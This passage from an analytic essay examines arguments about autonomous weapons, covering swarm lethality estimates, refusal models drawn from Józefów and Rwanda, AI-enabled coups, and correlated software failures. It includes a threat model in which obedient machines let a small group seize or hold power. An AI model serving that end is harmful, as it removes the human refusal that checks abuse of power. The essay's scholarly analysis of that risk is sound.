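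Russell replied with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Scharre answered in February 2018. In the extract that CNAS (2018) published, he writes that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible and disagreed as much about politics and human institutions as about engineering. Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, predicted that non-state groups would carry out more drone attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and eventually with drones that cooperate. He still thought such groups were unlikely to reach a scale that would justify talk of mass destruction.

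Russell's later position is closer to Scharre's than the titles of their articles suggest. In 2019 Breaking Defense described his worry as partly about terrorists building swarms in garages. On the 2021 podcast he says that amateur builders are not the main risk. They might make tens of such weapons, and an attack with those could have about ten times the toll of a typical terrorist bombing, but wiping out a city would take large-scale manufacturing. He fears that companies will do that manufacturing and that the weapons will then spread as Kalashnikovs have. He says 75 million Kalashnikovs are in private hands.

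Both men therefore think that the largest massacres would require factories, but they disagree about whether governments can control what the factories make. Russell's favourite precedent, chemical weapons, suggests that they can. Some chemical weapons involve simple chemistry, but states monitor the chemical industry, and few groups have obtained many of these weapons. Drones may be harder to control, because armies want millions of them for ordinary fighting and civilians use them too. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that President Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones.

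The first assumption Scharre disputed is therefore much less fanciful than it was in 2017, at least if we drop the words "as weapons of mass destruction". His objection to the fourth has held up better. Kallenborn points out that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with perhaps a billion dollars, tried to make a biological weapon and failed badly. Russell replies that no company sold biological weapons, whereas several already sell autonomous ones.

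### Range, shelter and warning

Bogosian, the former artilleryman who thinks autonomous weapons raise no special moral problem, raised more practical objections in 2020. Small drones cannot fly far, so an attack from one place can reach only a limited area. They take time to spread out, and people who see or hear them will warn others. At any moment most people are inside buildings or vehicles. If swarms became a serious threat, cities could add coverings and sensors, and people would spend more time indoors. Bogosian also doubted that any terrorist group could order hundreds of thousands of lethal drones without anyone noticing.

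The campaigners Bogosian was answering conceded that small states were a far greater danger than terrorists for attacks with more than a thousand casualties. But they objected that he imagined better defences without imagining better drones, and that people would already have lost a great deal if they had to live under cover. Bogosian replied that a scenario that assumes improvements in either drones or defences should assume improvements in both.

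Choussat's July 2026 article argues that the drones have improved faster. He thinks that few barriers remain to a weapon that kills people indiscriminately in a city, and that ethics and other military priorities now hold it back more than engineering does. Such a weapon wouldn't need to tell friend from enemy or find the weak points of armoured vehicles. He expects large swarms to become widely available eventually, whether in five years or fifteen, and to appeal more to rogue states that want a deterrent than to great powers that already have nuclear weapons.

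Bogosian's point about range is somewhat weaker now that drones in Ukraine fly much further than consumer models did in 2020. The points about shelter and warning seem less dated, although Choussat doubts that ordinary homes would protect people for long.

A commenter on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a post of Choussat's argument on the forum LessWrong, objected instead that someone who only wants to kill civilians at random already has cheaper and simpler ways to do it, and so would have little reason to use drones.

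This objection is strong against the indiscriminate swarm but weak against the selective swarm, which could do something older methods can't. The selective swarm is further off, though, because it needs better target recognition. The indiscriminate swarm is nearer to working but seems to add less to what killers can already do.

### What the evidence on defence shows

In 2020 Kallenborn thought the biggest difference between drone swarms and older weapons of mass destruction was that swarms are easier to defend against. Almost nothing protects a city from a nuclear bomb, but one inventory listed 537 systems on the market for stopping drones. Even so, in a model he cites of eight drones attacking an American destroyer, about four hit the ship when it used the defences it had at the time, and far fewer did when it also used available jamming equipment.

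Jamming does little against a drone that needs neither a pilot nor satellite navigation. Choussat considers this the main reason current success rates understate the danger. The remaining defences have to find the drone and physically stop it. Small, low-flying drones are hard to tell from birds on radar, and an interceptor may cost more than its target. Nets now cover miles of road in Ukraine, but they have to be in place before an attack.

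Cities are harder to defend than armies in other ways. Weaver, who develops drones, pointed out in 2017 that police cannot fire lasers or bullets over a crowd, and that a million-dollar system is outrageously expensive for a town but not for an army. Russell told Popular Science that he expected people to invent countermeasures, such as electromagnetic weapons or opposing swarms, but felt that we don't want to find out whether they would work against millions of drones.

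Figures from the war in Ukraine give different estimates of how deadly drones are. Choussat writes that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. If each of the rest killed one person, there would be one death for every four drones. The governor's figures for Kherson in August 2024 work out at one death for every 470 attacks.

In the earlier invented example, half the drones killed someone, and the ceiling on deaths per participant was 500. The ceiling falls to 250 if a quarter of the drones kill someone, and to about 2 at the Kherson rate, the same as for the artillery barrage in the first table. Killing 70,000 people, the lowest estimate for Hiroshima, would take 280,000 drones if a quarter of them killed someone. At the Kherson rate, it would take about 33 million, more than twenty times the number that Putin announced.

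Neither rate is a forecast. The higher one assumes that every drone that gets through kills somebody. The lower one includes attacks on vehicles and buildings, and people around Kherson had learned to take cover. In a surprise attack on an unprepared city, the rate would probably be higher than Kherson's at first and then fall as people hid. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and there is no good public evidence about fully autonomous drones in a city, so confident claims in either direction are unjustified.

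### If swarms never match a nuclear weapon

Kallenborn largely concedes that drone swarms would be less destructive than nuclear weapons. On the podcast he says that a million drones might do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that he can't imagine a swarm matching the largest hydrogen bombs. Swarms could still count as weapons of mass destruction, because the UN's list of such weapons includes chemical weapons, which by the figure he cites killed about 90,000 people in the whole of the First World War.

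The scale argument requires even less than that. It is that autonomy lets very few people kill very many, and two thousand could count as very many. If ten people could kill that many in an afternoon with weapons they had bought, they would have a power that few people have ever had, whether or not diplomats classed the weapon as one of mass destruction. The argument would fail only if defences kept deaths per participant close to the figure for artillery, as they would at the Kherson rate.

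But some of the more alarming claims depend on swarms matching nuclear weapons. A state that wants to deter its enemies has to be sure its threat will work, and Kallenborn thinks swarms are a poor deterrent because an enemy might stop them. Choussat disagrees, but if Kallenborn is right, swarms are unlikely to create the dilemma that Walzer saw in nuclear deterrence. If large swarms need factories and a way past air defences, there is also less reason to fear that any small group could threaten everyone's security.

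The scale argument is more convincing about governments than about terrorists, at least for now. Governments have the factories to build swarms, and a government that attacked people in its own territory would face few air defences. It could also choose whom to kill, which is the main way swarms differ from nuclear weapons. But a government already has soldiers and police who could do the killing, so autonomous weapons would add much to its power only if some of those soldiers and police might refuse.

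## Whether needing many people has restrained mass killing

Soldiers have sometimes refused to kill civilians, with very different results. Early in 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment shot dozens of demonstrators in Petrograd, then the Russian capital. The next morning they mutinied and called on neighbouring regiments to join them. Most of the garrison changed sides within days, and the tsar abdicated. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. The authorities replaced and later imprisoned him, and in June the army went in and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

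The scale argument relies on the assumption that needing many participants has restrained mass killing. The events in Petrograd fit that assumption, but those in Beijing don't. The strength of the restraint depends largely on how many refusals it takes to stop an attack and whether one refusal leads to others.

### A model of refusal

Suppose that an attack needs N people, that each refuses independently with probability r, and that k refusals are enough to stop it. Refusing can include deserting, stalling or tipping off the victims. Then:

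chance of stopping the attack = 1 − Σ C(N, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

The sum is the chance that fewer than k people refuse. If one refusal is enough to stop the killing, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, which rises quickly as N grows. This might describe a secret plan that a single leak would ruin. But many people in a massacre do interchangeable jobs, so the organisers can carry on without some of them. The table compares the two situations when each person has a 10% chance of refusing.

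| People needed | Chance of stopping the attack if one refusal is enough | Chance if at least a fifth must refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 19% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | Practically zero |

Suppose each participant independently has a 10% chance of refusing. If a single refusal can stop the killing, every extra participant makes the victims safer. But if stopping it requires a fifth of the participants to refuse, extra participants make the victims less safe, because the share who refuse in a large group will almost always be close to 10%, and the organisers can do without that many. Needing many people is therefore a strong restraint only if a few refusals can stop the plan, or if more people are inclined to refuse than the organisers can spare.

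People in the same unit also don't decide independently. Suppose each of 100 people has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop an attack. If they decided independently, someone would almost certainly refuse. If they all make the same choice half of the time and decide independently otherwise, the chance of stopping the attack falls to about 55%. If they always make the same choice, for example because they all do what their sergeant does, it falls to 10%, the same as for a single person.

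If a fifth must refuse, acting together has the opposite effect. The chance that enough people refuse rises from 0.2% to about 5% when the group acts together half the time, and to 10% when it always does. Mutinies seem to work this way. Soldiers acting separately on private doubts would hardly ever have brought a whole garrison to mutiny, but those who saw others refusing had much less to fear from joining them.

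### The police battalion at Józefów

The best-documented test of individual refusal comes from the Holocaust. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning 1991) uses the judicial interrogations of 210 former members of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men, to reconstruct the battalion's first mass shooting. Most of the rank and file were working-class men from Hamburg, one of Germany's least Nazified cities. Their average age was 39, so they had grown up before the Nazis took power.

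In July 1942 the battalion received orders to round up about 1,800 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everybody else. The commander, Major Trapp, had tears in his eyes when he told his men at daybreak. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others then stepped forward, bringing the total to between 2% and 3% of the battalion.

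More men got out of the shooting during the day. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty, some kept busy around the trucks, and some shot past their victims or gave up after a round or two. By mid-morning the officers feared they would not finish before nightfall, so they sent more men to the forest to shoot. By dusk the battalion had killed about 1,500 people. In *Ordinary Men*, Browning (2024) estimates that perhaps 10% of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers.

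Those refusals slowed the killing but did not stop it, much as the last column of the table would predict. The men who refused were also still useful for other tasks. A lieutenant who said beforehand that he could not take part in shooting women and children was assigned instead to escort the labourers to Lublin.

Fear of punishment doesn't explain the low numbers very well. Trapp had made the offer himself, in front of everyone. Browning adds that in hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant or lawyer could document a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to the dire punishment that defendants said was inevitable. But the men had only moments to decide, and most of those who accepted the offer did so after Trapp had defended the first man. If Trapp had let the captain go on shouting at him, the others might not have accepted.

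The policemen's reluctance still seems to have made the killings harder to organise. In later operations the battalion mostly forced people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, and auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps usually did the most brutal work of clearing the ghettos. According to Browning, the policemen came to feel they were not really taking part, because others did the killing out of their sight.

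The death camps themselves needed very few people. About 100 Germans came to them from the Nazi "euthanasia" programme, and auxiliaries outnumbered the German staff roughly four to one. In the camps of Operation Reinhard, the plan to murder the Jews of occupied Poland, a staff of perhaps 500 killed around 1.5 million people, or some 3,000 each. That average would be far lower if it included the police battalions, railway workers and officials who sent the victims there. But most of those people never had to kill anyone themselves, so they had less occasion to refuse. Organisers could therefore weaken the restraint by dividing up the work, long before machines could select targets.

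### Rwanda

In about a hundred days in 1994, killers in Rwanda murdered at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Many used machetes or clubs, so the killing needed a lot of labour. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part. If they killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people, there were two to five deaths per participant, about the same as at Józefów.

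The organisers of this genocide found enough killers within weeks, and many killed their own neighbours. This should have been close to impossible if needing many people were a strong restraint in general. Local officials and armed groups put heavy pressure on people to join in, so not all of the killers were eager.

Straus's estimate also implies that only about one in six or seven adult men in the Hutu majority took part in the killing. The model assumes that an attack needs N particular people. When organisers can recruit from a much larger population, as they could in Rwanda, the killing will go ahead even if most people take no part.

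The killing happened in both Józefów and Rwanda, so these cases may make the restraint look weaker than it is. A ruler who expects the army to refuse has good reason not to order a massacre, and that decision leaves little trace. Historians therefore can't count the massacres the restraint prevented, even though they can show that it often fails.

The need for many people probably restrained killing least where the perpetrators had come to regard the victims as enemies outside their own community, as in occupied Poland. It may be a stronger restraint when a government orders conscripts to fire on crowds that could include their own relatives. But in Rwanda, living next door to the victims did not stop the killers from treating them as enemies, so close ties are not a reliable restraint.

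### Rulers who no longer need their soldiers

The scale argument is therefore on firmer ground when it concerns a ruler facing a rebellious population than when it concerns the massacre of a hated minority. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the case in these steps:

1. Even dictators need other people to fight, govern and work for them.
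2. Those people sometimes refuse illegal or immoral orders, and their reluctance has been "a crucial check on power".
3. Machines that fully replaced soldiers could obey one person or a small group.
4. So a head of state or a general could seize power, or keep it, without persuading any soldiers to help.

The third step requires AI far more capable than any that existed when the report appeared, but it does not require an army made entirely of machines. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A ruler with a few thousand obedient machines might only need the rest of the army to stay in its barracks, and soldiers are more likely to agree to that than to shoot into a crowd.

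Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument about repression in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, he writes, and "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". His main fear about autonomous weapons is that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He worries about this in democracies as well as dictatorships, but he thinks these weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracies, so he does not object to machine selection in itself.

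Bogosian, a former artilleryman, disputes the claim that autonomous weapons would let governments crush all dissent. He argues that rebels are already outgunned, that lethal force plays a small part in controlling protests, and that a government fighting an insurgency needs local informants and legitimacy, which armed drones do not provide. He concedes that an army of very capable robots would free leaders from worrying about the loyalty of soldiers and police, but considers this too speculative to plan around.

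The point about firepower doesn't account for how some uprisings succeed. The crowds in Petrograd were also outgunned, but they won because the soldiers changed sides. The point about informants is stronger, since a drone can't learn who is organising a strike. But Amodei expects powerful AI to do much of that work too, by reading people's communications and compiling lists of those who disagree with the government. If so, a ruler could do without many of the informants as well as the soldiers.

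Dumouchel (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, raises a different objection, that autonomous weapons increase the number of people involved because they need maintenance, data, communications and constant monitoring, but concentrate the power to decide. Senior leaders can act directly on the battlefield without going through subordinates, who might disobey.

If Dumouchel is right, deaths per participant is an imperfect measure of the danger, because it counts technicians and handlers who may not know what the drones are for. Refusal can restrain killing only if people know what they are being asked to do early enough to prevent it. Thousands of people could contribute to an attack when only three of them know that in time. The technicians might find out afterwards and stop work, which would matter more in a long campaign of repression than in a massacre that lasts one afternoon.

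Engineers could also try to train the weapons to follow the law and refuse orders to break it, as Forethought proposes for military AI. This might work well, but a thousand drones running the same software would tend to all refuse or all obey. In the model, they would provide roughly one chance of refusal, while a thousand soldiers would provide between one and a thousand.

### Machines without fear or anger

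Removing people from the killing could also prevent some atrocities, because people commit atrocities that nobody ordered, out of fear, hatred or revenge, and a machine has none of these motives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case that autonomous weapons would therefore behave better than soldiers, and *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* explains and defends it.

Arkin asks only that the machine do better than the average soldier. His main evidence of how soldiers behave is a US Army Surgeon General's study of American troops in Iraq, in which soldiers admitted to war crimes or said they had seen crimes that went unreported. A robot feels no anger over the death of a friend. It also doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can hold its fire in moments of doubt when a soldier might reasonably shoot first.

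Arkin's design includes a software check that blocks the weapon from firing unless the attack satisfies the laws of war and the rules of engagement. When the machine is uncertain, it doesn't fire. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* applies this to the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. A drone of this design would have had the hospital's coordinates on its list of protected places and would not have fired by itself, although a human could have overridden it.

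This is a serious argument about one kind of atrocity. Browning distinguishes "battlefield frenzy", as in the American massacre of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, from "atrocity by policy", which a government plans and its forces carry out with calculation. Removing anger should reduce the first kind. But most of the policemen at Józefów had never seen battle or lost a comrade, so they had nothing to avenge. The strong emotions in the accounts of that day are mostly distress and disgust, which made some men stop shooting. A machine would have felt neither, and the officers would not have needed to call in more shooters.

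Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, base their case against autonomous weapons on cold, organised killing of this kind. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three processes that weaken people's resistance to mass violence. When an authority orders or approves the violence, people feel less need to judge it for themselves. When the work becomes routine, people have fewer occasions to raise moral questions. When the victims seem less than human, moral rules no longer seem to apply to them.

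Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three. Operators tend to defer to a system that seems more rational than they are and that they rarely understand. Designers, programmers and commanders each do a small technical task, and none of them has to face the whole operation. The software turns a person into data that does or doesn't match a category, and the person can't show that the category is wrong.

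One of Renic and Schwarz's examples is the Vietnam War, where the American military measured progress by counting enemy dead. This encouraged soldiers to kill as many suspected enemies as possible and to define "enemy" very loosely. Another is the American drone programme, which began by targeting confirmed senior terrorists and moved on to less important targets as the killing became routine. Renic and Schwarz say that autonomous weapons are not morally close to the mass killings of the twentieth century, but that the weapons recreate some of the conditions that made those killings easier.

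However, Kelman's three processes all work on people. They apply well to an analyst who has 20 seconds to approve each name on a list, but less well to a fully autonomous attack, where they can act only on the remaining commanders, programmers and officials. The historical evidence also fits awkwardly with the scale argument, because the more easily an organisation can turn ordinary people into compliant killers, the less restraint there was for autonomous weapons to remove. If nearly everyone obeys in the end, replacing them with machines mainly saves time and money.

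Still, these processes take time, and they never work on everybody. At Józefów, 10% to 20% of the men remained unwilling, and the organisers had to plan around them. Machines would spare a government that effort. Whether machines would reduce atrocities overall depends on whether the atrocities soldiers commit on their own or the ones governments order are more common and more deadly. The largest massacres, including the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide, were government policy. An army that wants to obey the law might well kill fewer civilians with Arkin's machines, but a government that wants to kill civilians would not install his software, and *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* acknowledges that other militaries could make firing the default.

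### Scale, autonomy or command

The concern about losing human refusal is mainly about command, meaning how many people must knowingly agree before an attack can go ahead. A ruler who staffs a fleet of piloted drones with fanatics has little reason to fear refusal, even though a person selects every target, and the pilots around Kherson show that such people can be found. An autonomous force can preserve the restraint if enough independent people have to approve its use. Autonomy matters because it lets a ruler do without the people who used to be necessary, and scale matters because sole control of one drone is not much of a threat to a population.

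Forethought suggests two ways to divide command over autonomous weapons. One is to give each of many junior officers a small group of weapons, so that a general can use a large force only through them. The other is to require several people to approve any order to the whole force. In the model, these work very differently. If 100 officers control 100 drones each and each officer has a 10% chance of refusing, the general loses about 1,000 of 10,000 drones and attacks with the rest. If five people must all approve the attack and each has the same chance of refusing, there is a 41% chance that the attack doesn't happen.

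Five people with a veto could therefore be a much stronger restraint than the 500 policemen at Józefów, none of whom could stop the shooting by refusing to take part. But a ruler who can choose the five will choose people who are unlikely to refuse and likely to follow one another's lead, and five such people are easier to find than an army of them.

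## How one fault is repeated across many weapons

A commander who means to obey the law can still release weapons that attack civilians, because their software may make a mistake. If all the weapons run the same program, they may all make it on the same afternoon. This version of the scale argument needs no tyrant or terrorist:

1. Copies of a program share its faults.
2. Conditions that bring out a fault in one weapon will often bring it out in many others at about the same time.
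3. If nobody has to approve each attack, there may be no chance to see the first mistake and prevent the rest.
4. So an army that releases many copies at once risks a far larger accident than the error rate of one weapon suggests.

### The same average with a different spread

Suppose an army releases 10,000 weapons, each with a 1% chance of making a wrongful attack. If the errors have independent causes, such as a dirty lens on one weapon and a loose wire in another, there will be 100 wrongful attacks on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 10. The total will nearly always fall between 70 and 130.

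Now suppose that the weapons have no individual defects, but there is a 1% chance that a single fault affects all of them. The average number of wrongful attacks is still 100, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 10,000. The standard deviation is about 995.

Real weapons would probably fall somewhere in between. For N weapons that each have a probability p of error:

standard deviation = √(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

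Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two weapons. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.01 increases the standard deviation from 10 to about 100, so in a large fleet even a slight tendency to err together makes outcomes much more variable.

Machines sometimes fail together. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats in May 2025 when the boats rejected their inputs and idled. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The boats relied on autonomy software from the defence company Anduril, and four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected its configuration. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, objected to the newspaper's coverage. TBPN Digest (2025) summarises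 his view as being that a boat that stops after a faulty command has worked correctly. He has a point, since a weapon that fails by stopping is much safer than one that fails by firing. But if every boat reacts to a bad command in the same way, the command can evidently have the same effect as a bad program.

The fleet with the shared fault may not be morally worse. Each civilian nearby faces the same risk from either fleet. The two are also equal under the rule of proportionality, if "expected" harm means the average. Someone could even prefer the shared fault, because it leaves a 99% chance that nobody suffers a wrongful attack, whereas independent errors make some wrongful attacks practically certain.

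On the other hand, harm can grow faster than the number of attacks. Hospitals that can cope with 100 wounded people can't cope with 10,000, and a massacre in one afternoon is more likely to start a wider war than scattered mistakes are. A shared fault is also harder to learn from. If it has a 1% chance of appearing in each campaign, there is a 60% chance that 50 campaigns will pass without a wrongful attack, and by then people will trust the weapons. These seem like good reasons to demand a lower average error rate from weapons that are likely to fail together.

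### Testing, staggered release and varied software

If each weapon has an independent 1% chance of error, a trial of 300 should reveal about three errors, with only a 5% chance of revealing none. But a shared fault may appear only in particular conditions. Testing 300 weapons on the same range would then reveal little more than testing one, so testers need a wide range of conditions more than a large number of weapons.

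Testing can still miss an obvious fault. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes eight F-22 fighters that crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computer systems shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Everybody knew about the date line, but no test had revealed what it would do to the software. Scharre also reports that rigorous testing has in some cases cut errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. At that rate, the more than 20 million lines in the F-35 fighter would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most might be harmless. Proving mathematically that a program meets its specification could eliminate many of these errors, but it would not correct a mistake in the specification itself.

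An advantage of shared software is that engineers can correct every copy once they find the fault, whereas a general could not quickly correct the judgement of 10,000 soldiers.

An army could also release 100 weapons first and hold back the other 9,900 until it sees the results. If a shared fault, when present, shows up in the first group 90% of the time, the chance of 10,000 wrongful attacks falls from 1% to 0.1%. But the army would lose the element of surprise, and an army that wants to overwhelm enemy defences will want to send all its weapons at once.

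A third approach divides the fleet among ten separately written programs, each with its own 1% chance of a fault that affects all 1,000 of its copies.

| Release of 10,000 weapons | Average wrongful attacks | Chance of 1,000 or more | Chance of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at once, independent errors | 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| All at once, one shared fault | 100 | 1% | 1% |
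| 100 first, then the rest, one shared fault | 11 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All at once, ten separate programs | 100 | 9.6% | Practically zero |

Using different software across weapons makes a large accident more likely but the largest one much less likely. That is probably a good trade, but only if the programs don't share the same faults. Ten teams that train their programs on the same pictures of enemy trucks may all produce programs that mistake the same kind of bus for a truck.

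Different systems also have to operate near one another. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, describes a US Navy test off California in which one company's drone boat stalled and a rival company's drone boat ran into its side and vaulted over the deck.

### Damage before a person can intervene

The probability of failure is only half of the risk. Scharre recommends comparing weapons by how much damage each could do, once it starts to fail, before a person can correct it. This depends on the warhead and the surroundings, the weapon's range, its rate of fire, its ammunition, and the time a person needs to notice the problem and act. These factors suggest a rough upper limit for a fleet with a shared fault:

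wrongful shots = W × (the smaller of m and vt)

W is the number of weapons in use, m is the number of shots each carries, v is the number of shots each fires per minute, and t is the number of minutes before somebody stops them. If 100 drones each carry six missiles and fire one every ten minutes, they can fire 200 missiles at the wrong targets when operators are able to stop them after 20 minutes. If jamming has cut the link, they can fire all 600.

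Scharre applies the idea to four weapons that attack radars and could all use the same sensor and software. Two are real, the HARM missile and the Harpy, and two are hypothetical drones that return to base after a mission.

| Weapon | What could happen if its software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars |
| --- | --- |
| HARM | It can hit only something within its view during its short flight, and the crew can stop firing more. |
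| Harpy | It has hours to find a wrong target, and the crew may be unable to recall others already in the air. |
| Drone that needs approval for each target | One missile may go astray before the controller halts the attacks. |
| Drone that needs no approval | It can go on attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles, perhaps over thousands of miles. |

So two weapons can be equally good at recognising radars and still pose very different risks. This is a practical reason to treat an autonomous weapon differently from a guided missile, even if letting a machine choose a target is not wrong in itself.

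The reason gets stronger as the number of weapons grows, because a fault shared by 500 Harpies in the air could lead to 500 wrongful attacks. Firing 500 HARMs normally takes 500 decisions, so the crews could stop after the first few mistakes. They would lose most of that chance to stop if they fired all the missiles in one salvo.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Scharre's main military evidence is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew, after mistaking it for a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed badly, as it had in many training exercises. A human operator had to approve the shot, and did so after accepting the machine's identification.

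After that the army kept its Patriots on standby. On 2 April, probably because of electromagnetic interference, one of them showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The operator switched the system to "ready", either not knowing or forgetting that in its current mode it would then fire automatically. It fired, and the missile hit an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile headed for that aircraft.

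These two attacks on friendly aircraft made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past 60 batteries, so the system had millions of opportunities to make such a mistake. Scharre points out that a one in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft at each encounter sounds safe, yet it would produce about 100 attacks over a million encounters.

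Neither case was a mass failure. The Tornado's crew died even though a person had to approve the attack, which shows that human approval can fail. Scharre accepts this but claims that people kept two accidents from turning into many, and that a Patriot nobody could observe or halt might have kept firing.

The Tornado case supports that claim fairly well. Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and the day after the Tornado's loss another battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed its radar, so the misidentification looks like a fault that many batteries shared. The second shootdown supports the claim less well. Its cause was so unusual that Scharre himself thinks it would probably not have recurred, and it happened after people had stepped in to prevent automatic firing.

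### Machines that react to each other

A large accident doesn't require a shared fault. Two different programs can each work as their designers intended and still cause one together.

Scharre's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. According to the official report, an automated program completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed traders' programs reacted by driving prices down further. Others dispute that account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and independent researchers found several causes. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

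The crash is good evidence that competing programs can act too fast for the people supervising them, but weak evidence about copies of one program. If anything, it weakens the case for relying on varied software, since the programs belonged to rival firms. It is also an imperfect model of war. Trading programs act in milliseconds, whereas drones take minutes to reach a target and can run out of ammunition. But share prices can recover, and exchanges now have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast. In war, no outside authority could impose such a halt. Scharre thinks a person who approves each attack can serve the same purpose by keeping one failure from leading straight to the next.

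In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war". Suppose two countries send armed drones to patrol a disputed border and allow them to return fire. A drone on one side mistakes a flare for a missile and shoots. If each shot provokes r shots in reply on average, the exchange dies out when r is below 1 and grows when r is above 1. With r at 1.5, ten rounds of replies bring the total to about 171 shots. This takes less than a minute if each round lasts five seconds, but five hours if each lasts half an hour, which gives someone time to telephone the other side.

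In this model, speed gives people less time to stop the exchange, though it doesn't make each reply larger. Neither country can test for the problem properly, because the other keeps its software secret. Each also has a reason to remove its own people from the process if it expects the enemy's machines to be faster, even if it distrusts its own machines' decisions.

Scharre's favourite example of what people contribute is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Petrov doubted the system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He told his superiors it was a malfunction, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

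Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replies that modern language models seem able to take the stakes into account and assess whether five missiles make sense. That weakens the contrast with Petrov, but if the same model controlled every weapon, a mistaken judgement could still affect them all. People don't reliably show Petrov's scepticism either, since the operator who approved the shot at the Tornado trusted a machine that was wrong.

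### Expected deaths and the risk of a wider war

The campaigners who priced a drone killing at $400 in 2020 also tried to compare the soldiers that autonomous weapons might save with the people a wider war might kill. Suppose that N soldiers would die in a war fought by people, which has a probability p of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. The expected number of deaths is N + pM. If machines replace the soldiers but raise the probability to q, it is qM. The change is therefore:

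qM − (N + pM) = (q − p)M − N

The campaigners mistakenly printed (q − p)(M − N) instead. Their version implies that any increase in the risk of nuclear war takes more lives than it saves, but the correct version implies this only if q − p is greater than N/M.

If N is 50,000 and M is one billion, the threshold is a risk increase of one in 20,000. Raising the risk from 1% to 1.1% would then result in 950,000 more expected deaths. Raising it by only one in 100,000 would result in 40,000 fewer expected deaths, whereas the printed formula gives about 10,000 more.

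Bogosian doubted that the risk would rise much. He argued that making conflicts easier to start doesn't necessarily make them more destructive overall, and that incidents should be less likely to escalate if fewer people die at the beginning. He estimated that state conflicts kill 87,000 people a year, so cutting those deaths by a quarter would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years. He agreed that a 10% rise in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this benefit, but thought it was too pessimistic to expect a rise that large.

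The rise in the risk of nuclear war that would offset the 650,000 lives depends on guesses about how likely and how deadly such a war would be. The campaigners cited estimates that it would kill between one and seven billion people and had a 0.5% to 20% chance of happening in the next few decades. At the lowest figures, a 13% rise in the existing risk would offset those lives. With four billion deaths and a 10% chance, a rise of less than 0.2% would be enough.

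Nobody can measure the effect of a new weapon on the risk of nuclear war that precisely. The same formula also implies that, if Bogosian is right that machines make escalation less likely, even a tiny reduction in risk could save more people than the number of soldiers the machines replace. The comparison shows that escalation affects the total more than soldiers' lives do, as Bogosian came to accept, but it doesn't show whether autonomous weapons make escalation more likely. It also leaves out remotely piloted weapons, which would spare many of the same soldiers without requiring machines to react to each other.

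### When human armies fail together

Scharre thinks differences between people protect armies from mass failure. People in the same situation may reach different conclusions, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

But armies work hard to make soldiers act alike. Soldiers share orders, maps, doctrine and rules of engagement, any of which can be wrong, and panic can spread through a regiment. The body counts in Vietnam misled soldiers in many units at once. Comparing a fleet of identical weapons with 10,000 people who err independently would therefore be unfair. If each soldier had a 1% chance of error and the correlation between soldiers' errors were 0.1, the standard deviation of the number of errors would be about 315, the same as for the weapons with ten separate programs.

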